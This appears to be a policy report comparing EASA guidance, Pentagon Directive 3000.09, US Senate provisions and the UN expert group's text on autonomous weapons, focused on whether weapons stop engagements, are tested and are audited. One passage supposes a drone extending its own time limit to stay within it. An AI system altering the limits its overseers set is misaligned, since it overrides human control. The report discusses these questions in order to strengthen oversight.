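In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants, usually manufacturers, to verify that the defined operating conditions and the datasets are appropriate. They then have to test the model's stability throughout those conditions, including edge cases, and its robustness in bad weather such as snow and fog. The robustness tests should also include out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. EASA considers mathematical proof methods promising for this but notes that, so far, they seem to work only for small regions around particular inputs.

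Monitoring continues in flight. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarize the certification guidance as requiring "mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions" and a check that those conditions match the training distribution. Their examples include altitude, lighting, rain and a geofence. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, from the same center, reports a flight test and assesses it against EASA's objectives. The paper also shows an aircraft aborting a landing because puppets standing in for people were on the ground. This abort is close to what Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon, although the puppets represented a danger that the engineers had already listed.

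EASA is more cautious about some of the methods a novelty detector might use. Its 2024 guidance initially limits unsupervised learning, in which a model trains without labelled answers, to components with low assurance requirements, partly because applicants may find it harder to verify how well such a model will perform on new data. Many novelty detectors, including those that learn to reconstruct familiar images, train this way. By the same reasoning, a regulator would hesitate to make such a detector the main safeguard against a fatal mistake.

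The European rules are unfinished too. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them. Only a draft, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends it to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). That draft is the closest civilian counterpart to guidance for an autonomous weapon.

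EASA's approach ties evidence more closely to a declared set of conditions than the Pentagon's guidebooks do. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for, and whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. American programmes could ask the same questions about a munition before testing begins. The Pentagon's guidance is more explicit about testing the monitor and the switch to a fallback. EASA's robustness objectives specify the kinds of test to run but, like the American list, set no acceptable miss rate for unfamiliar inputs.

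The problem is also easier in aviation because an airline can ground an aircraft in weather that its model wasn't trained on, and other air traffic generally tries to be visible and predictable. A military can adopt the practice of declaring and monitoring operating conditions, but its testers must also account for an opponent who is looking for inputs they missed.

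## Who checks compliance and what pending rules would add

Most of the evidence that a weapon terminates an engagement or seeks operator input comes from the organisation that wants the weapon. Directive 3000.09 makes each military service responsible for designing and testing its autonomous weapons, training their operators and monitoring the weapons in use. Other offices set standards, check some of the results and approve certain weapons. If the Army bought the loitering munition, the work would divide roughly as follows.

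| Stage | Who acts | What they can learn about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The Army, under standards from Pentagon offices | Whether the munition has numerical limits for missed flags and false alarms |
| Approval before formal development | Three senior officials | Whether the design provides for stopping |
| Developmental tests | The Army, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering | Whether the munition stops on a test range |
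| Operational tests | The Army, overseen in some programmes by the test office | Whether it stops under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | Whether tests assessed reliability, with no separate item on stopping |
| Use | The Army, in coordination with the research and test offices | Whether changed conditions call for more tests |

The director of operational test and evaluation runs the test office and does not answer to the services. The office sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. It must also approve the operational test plans of major acquisition programmes and any others designated for its oversight. A cheap munition could fall into neither group, and the Army would then largely judge its own tests.

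A working group helps the senior officials with their reviews. Its members include lawyers, Joint Staff officers and representatives of the test office, and all must be federal employees or active-duty troops. The group also advises a service on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the service asks. If the Army decides that its munition is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, it must document that decision, but the directive does not name an outside office that must agree.

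The Army's own checks matter more after a software update. Testers look for new operating states and must also confirm that the update has not degraded "critical safety features". A retrained novelty detector could start accepting drilling trucks without adding a new state, so testers might overlook the change unless the programme had listed the detector as a critical safety feature.

Two new organisations could complicate this division of work. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The Pentagon is also setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, the headquarters that Vincent described. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command, defence agencies and field activities responsible for testing and monitoring weapons and submitting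 them for review. If the new command starts to buy or modify weapons, a revised directive would have to specify which of these duties the command takes on.

### Who would own the requirement for a novelty detector

The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the under secretary works with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements that put the department's broad AI principles and its responsible-AI strategy into practice, rather than requirements that start from particular components.

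The munition's clock and geofence are clearly non-AI elements, and its recognition model is an AI element. A novelty detector combines both kinds, since a neural network may produce its score while conventional software applies the threshold and ends the dive. The directive does not assign this whole sequence to one office, so each office could approve its own part without anyone specifying how often the munition must stop when it should.

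The principle closest to the terminate-or-seek-input requirement calls for AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". That wording alone gives testers no clear standard for failing a munition. A testable version might read: "When an outside team presents 299 unfamiliar vehicles, the munition must flag every one at least 330 metres from impact, and it must break off needlessly in no more than 5% of ordinary engagements." The 330-metre figure comes from the earlier example, in which the munition needed 12 seconds to consult an operator and turn away.

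The under secretary for research and engineering seems the best official to take responsibility for such a requirement. That office already oversees the setting of minimum risk and reliability thresholds for autonomy, and the directive does not split that task into AI and non-AI parts. The chief digital and AI officer, who issues guidance on testing AI, could specify how to choose the unfamiliar vehicles. The Army would then write the numbers into its contract, and the developer would have to meet them.

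### The waiver for urgent military need

The directive requires senior officials to verify at only one point that a weapon's design provides for stopping an engagement or seeking operator input, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive that check. The general policy and the testing rules still apply under a waiver.

The directive does not define "urgent military need", set an expiry date for a waiver or require a review once the emergency has passed. A munition that the military rushed into one war could stay in service for years without being reviewed. There is a reasonable case for a waiver, since troops facing a new threat may not be able to wait for two rounds of approval. The same case applies equally to a waiver that expires after a year unless officials have completed the review.

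### What outsiders can learn about a review

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to say whether any autonomous weapon had gone through the process and did not explain why, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. One defence official said in August 2023 that the process had started but suggested that the details were classified.

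Because of this silence, outsiders cannot tell whether senior officials approved a particular weapon, the deputy secretary waived its review, the service judged it exempt, or nobody submitted it. Secrecy about some details is justified, because an enemy who knew the munition's threshold, or which vehicles it had failed to flag, could use that knowledge to fool it. But the department could publish the number of approvals, rejections and waivers each year without helping an enemy do this.

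| Who | What they can check | What they may be unable to check |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers | The design, the test plans and the test results, including failed runs if they ask for them | How often the weapon will meet conditions nobody listed |
| Congress | Approvals and policy changes, through reports and classified briefings | Test data that the department does not hand over |
| Allies | Whatever a sale or a joint operation gives them access to | How a weapon that flies near their troops behaves after a flag |
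| The public | The directive and the published test guidance | Whether any particular weapon complies |

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees when it changes the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires it to report yearly through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees can learn from these reports which weapons went through the process, but their staff would also need the test results to judge whether a weapon stops when it should.

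Individual members of Congress have to rely on asking questions. Senator Ruben Gallego's letter to Hegseth of 12 June 2026 contained more than half a dozen, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Among other things, he asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation then still taking shape, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, and how the new directive would protect against the risks of autonomous weapons and of AI-generated targeting recommendations. Gallego warned that an accident could make the United States lose access to foreign bases and airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems".

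Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed the senator in mid-June.

### Cuts to the test office

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though Congress sets the final budget. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered the office to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous government workforce.

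A smaller office could still approve test plans, but it would have less time to question them. The flaws most likely to matter for a novelty detector are easy to miss in a summary of the results. A contractor might count repeated photographs of one vehicle as separate trials, or leave out failed runs. Finding these flaws takes analysts who can go through the raw data, and the services have less incentive than the office to look for them in weapons they want to field.

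### The Senate committee's provisions

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which would turn the directive's senior review into law. The draft would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association reports that the provisions largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the provisions are meant to regulate these weapons without discouraging their use.

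A law requiring the review would prevent the department from dropping it the next time it rewrites the directive. But if Congress copied the current lists into law, the pre-fielding list would still lack an explicit check on whether the weapon stops an engagement.

Several other provisions would affect how easily an auditor could check the requirement.

| Provision | What an auditor could do with it | What it leaves open |
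|---|---|---|
| Methods for intervention or termination | Order a stop at each stage of an attack and time the response | Whether the weapon must also stop without an order |
| Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control | Disable a function and see whether an operator can take over | What the weapon does if the link has failed |
| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | Check what the operator saw before a decision | Whether "adequate" includes a novelty flag |
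| Records of target-selection data and logic | Reconstruct why the weapon attacked | Whether the records survive the attack |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Look for patterns across weapons | How many engagements went as intended |

The first two provisions mainly help a person stop a weapon, which is only part of what the directive requires. A munition with a good abort button but no novelty detector might satisfy the Senate's wording and still strike the drilling truck after losing its communications link.

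Records of target selection would probably help an auditor most. For each frame, the munition could store the time, its position, the model's label, the novelty score, the threshold and the state of the link. The record should also include any question to the operator, the reply and the software version. At 100 bytes a frame, the 600 frames of a 20-second engagement take up 60 kilobytes, which a one-megabit-per-second link can send in half a second. Sending all 600 images at 100 kilobytes each would take eight minutes, but the munition could send one image a second during flight.

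Recovering the records is harder. A munition that breaks off and lands keeps its full record, but one that strikes its target destroys any records it has not transmitted, and jamming can block transmission. An auditor would therefore have good records of stopped engagements but poor records of strikes, even though missed flags are found only among the strikes. Requiring munitions to transmit a minimum record before the last point at which they can terminate an engagement would reduce this bias, at least where the link works.

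Records can also reveal errors that no novelty detector would catch. NOTUS reports that the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in its 2026 war with Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled the school a military facility. A record of the target-selection data could show how old the label was and whether anyone had checked it.

Each programme would have to report its total number of engagements to the incident repository along with its incidents, because five wrongful strikes in 100 engagements is a far higher rate than five in 10,000. Analysts would also have to interpret near misses with care. If a munition turns away from an ambulance after a flag, the event is a near miss, but it is also a success for the terminate-or-seek-input requirement. A weapon with a better detector could therefore produce more near-miss reports than one that failed to detect the ambulance.

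NOTUS also reports that the Senate bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. This would help address the committees' lack of test data, particularly if the details included the false alarm rate and the failed runs. The bill is still a committee draft, and both chambers can change or remove its provisions before a bill reaches the president.

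### The UN expert group's text

Governments have been negotiating similar limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed. The report sets out "elements of an instrument" but leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

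The report covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, without intervention by an operator. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained before the adoption that a weapon's purpose does not matter. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to a United Nations transcript.

Directive 3000.09 instead separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by intended use. Capability is easier for an outsider to check, because engineers can test whether a drone's software can choose and attack a target alone, but they cannot observe how a military intends to use it. Anduril's Altius drones, which could carry out a whole mission without an operator, might therefore count as autonomous under the UN wording even if a military always kept an operator in charge.

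In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari raises a different problem. Earlier drafts required a weapon and its components to be functionally integrated, but the final text covers any combination "operating together". In a network, one drone might spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere might identify it, and the closest weapon might attack. Sari points out that the combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance what counts as the weapon.

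This would also make a novelty detector hard to certify, because the miss rate testers measured with one drone's camera might not hold on a drone with a different camera.

### Limits, control and deactivation

Paragraph 36 of the UN text, on control and human judgment, is the closest to the American requirement. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists the main components of the draft then under discussion. States were still changing the text that week, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, so the comparison below describes the draft and may not match the adopted wording.

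| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints | Time, space, scale, type of target and number of engagements |
| Changes to the limits | No explicit rule on who may change them | Only a human may change the target and mission parameters |
| Stopping | The weapon terminates the engagement or obtains operator input | Ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon |
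| Responsibility | Commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon |

A limit on the number of engagements would be a valuable addition because a weapon can count its attacks as reliably as it can track time. Suppose that an armed drone makes a wrongful strike in one of every 400 engagements, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful strike before an operator reviews the mission is about 1% if the drone may attack four times, and about 10% if it may attack 40 times. The limit restricts how much damage a faulty detector can do before someone looks at the results, though it doesn't make any single attack safer.

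In principle, a drone that has almost run out of time could comply with its time limit by extending it. The rule on changing parameters would prevent this. The directive's reference to "commander and operator intentions" implies that a drone may not extend its own limit, and the UN draft explicitly prohibited it.

The directive requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, which are useful if a person notices a problem and can reach the weapon in time. The terminate-or-seek-input requirement also obliges the weapon to end the engagement when nobody sends a command. None of the components that Human Rights Watch listed contains that duty.

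Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger. It wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", because "control" alone could describe a computer's control of a weapon. It also called for banning autonomous weapons that target people and for adding references to human rights law, but was willing to leave both to later negotiations. The group settled on "control and human judgment". Greece had preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

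Afterwards, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

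### States that want to keep national discretion

Russia argued at the same meeting that humans should control autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how. It considers existing international law sufficient and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Under this approach, each state could choose whether to require its weapons to terminate an engagement or seek operator input. A state could instead rely entirely on a commander's decision before launch.

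Türkiye accepted the report with similar reservations. Before the adoption, its delegate said that the phrase "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. Türkiye also read the rule on parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, including to navigate and protect itself, within limits a human had already authorized. This reading is compatible with the directive, which lets a weapon select targets on its own within its intended limits.

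Türkiye's delegate also said that the report should not require states to share source code or training data, a condition that would make compliance harder to check from outside. Those are legitimate military secrets, but inspectors who cannot examine the training data would struggle to judge which inputs a novelty detector should flag. They could still run blind tests with vehicles they chose themselves, if the weapon's owner let them.

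States took up the question of a treaty at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. By the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter report critical of the result, describes how the text weakened over the final days. An early proposal called for states to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on 21 November, the last morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

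The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text, and concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. China and the United Kingdom had favoured continuing the work within it. For now, the UN process puts no new legal obligation on the United States to keep the terminate-or-seek-input requirement when the Pentagon rewrites its directive.
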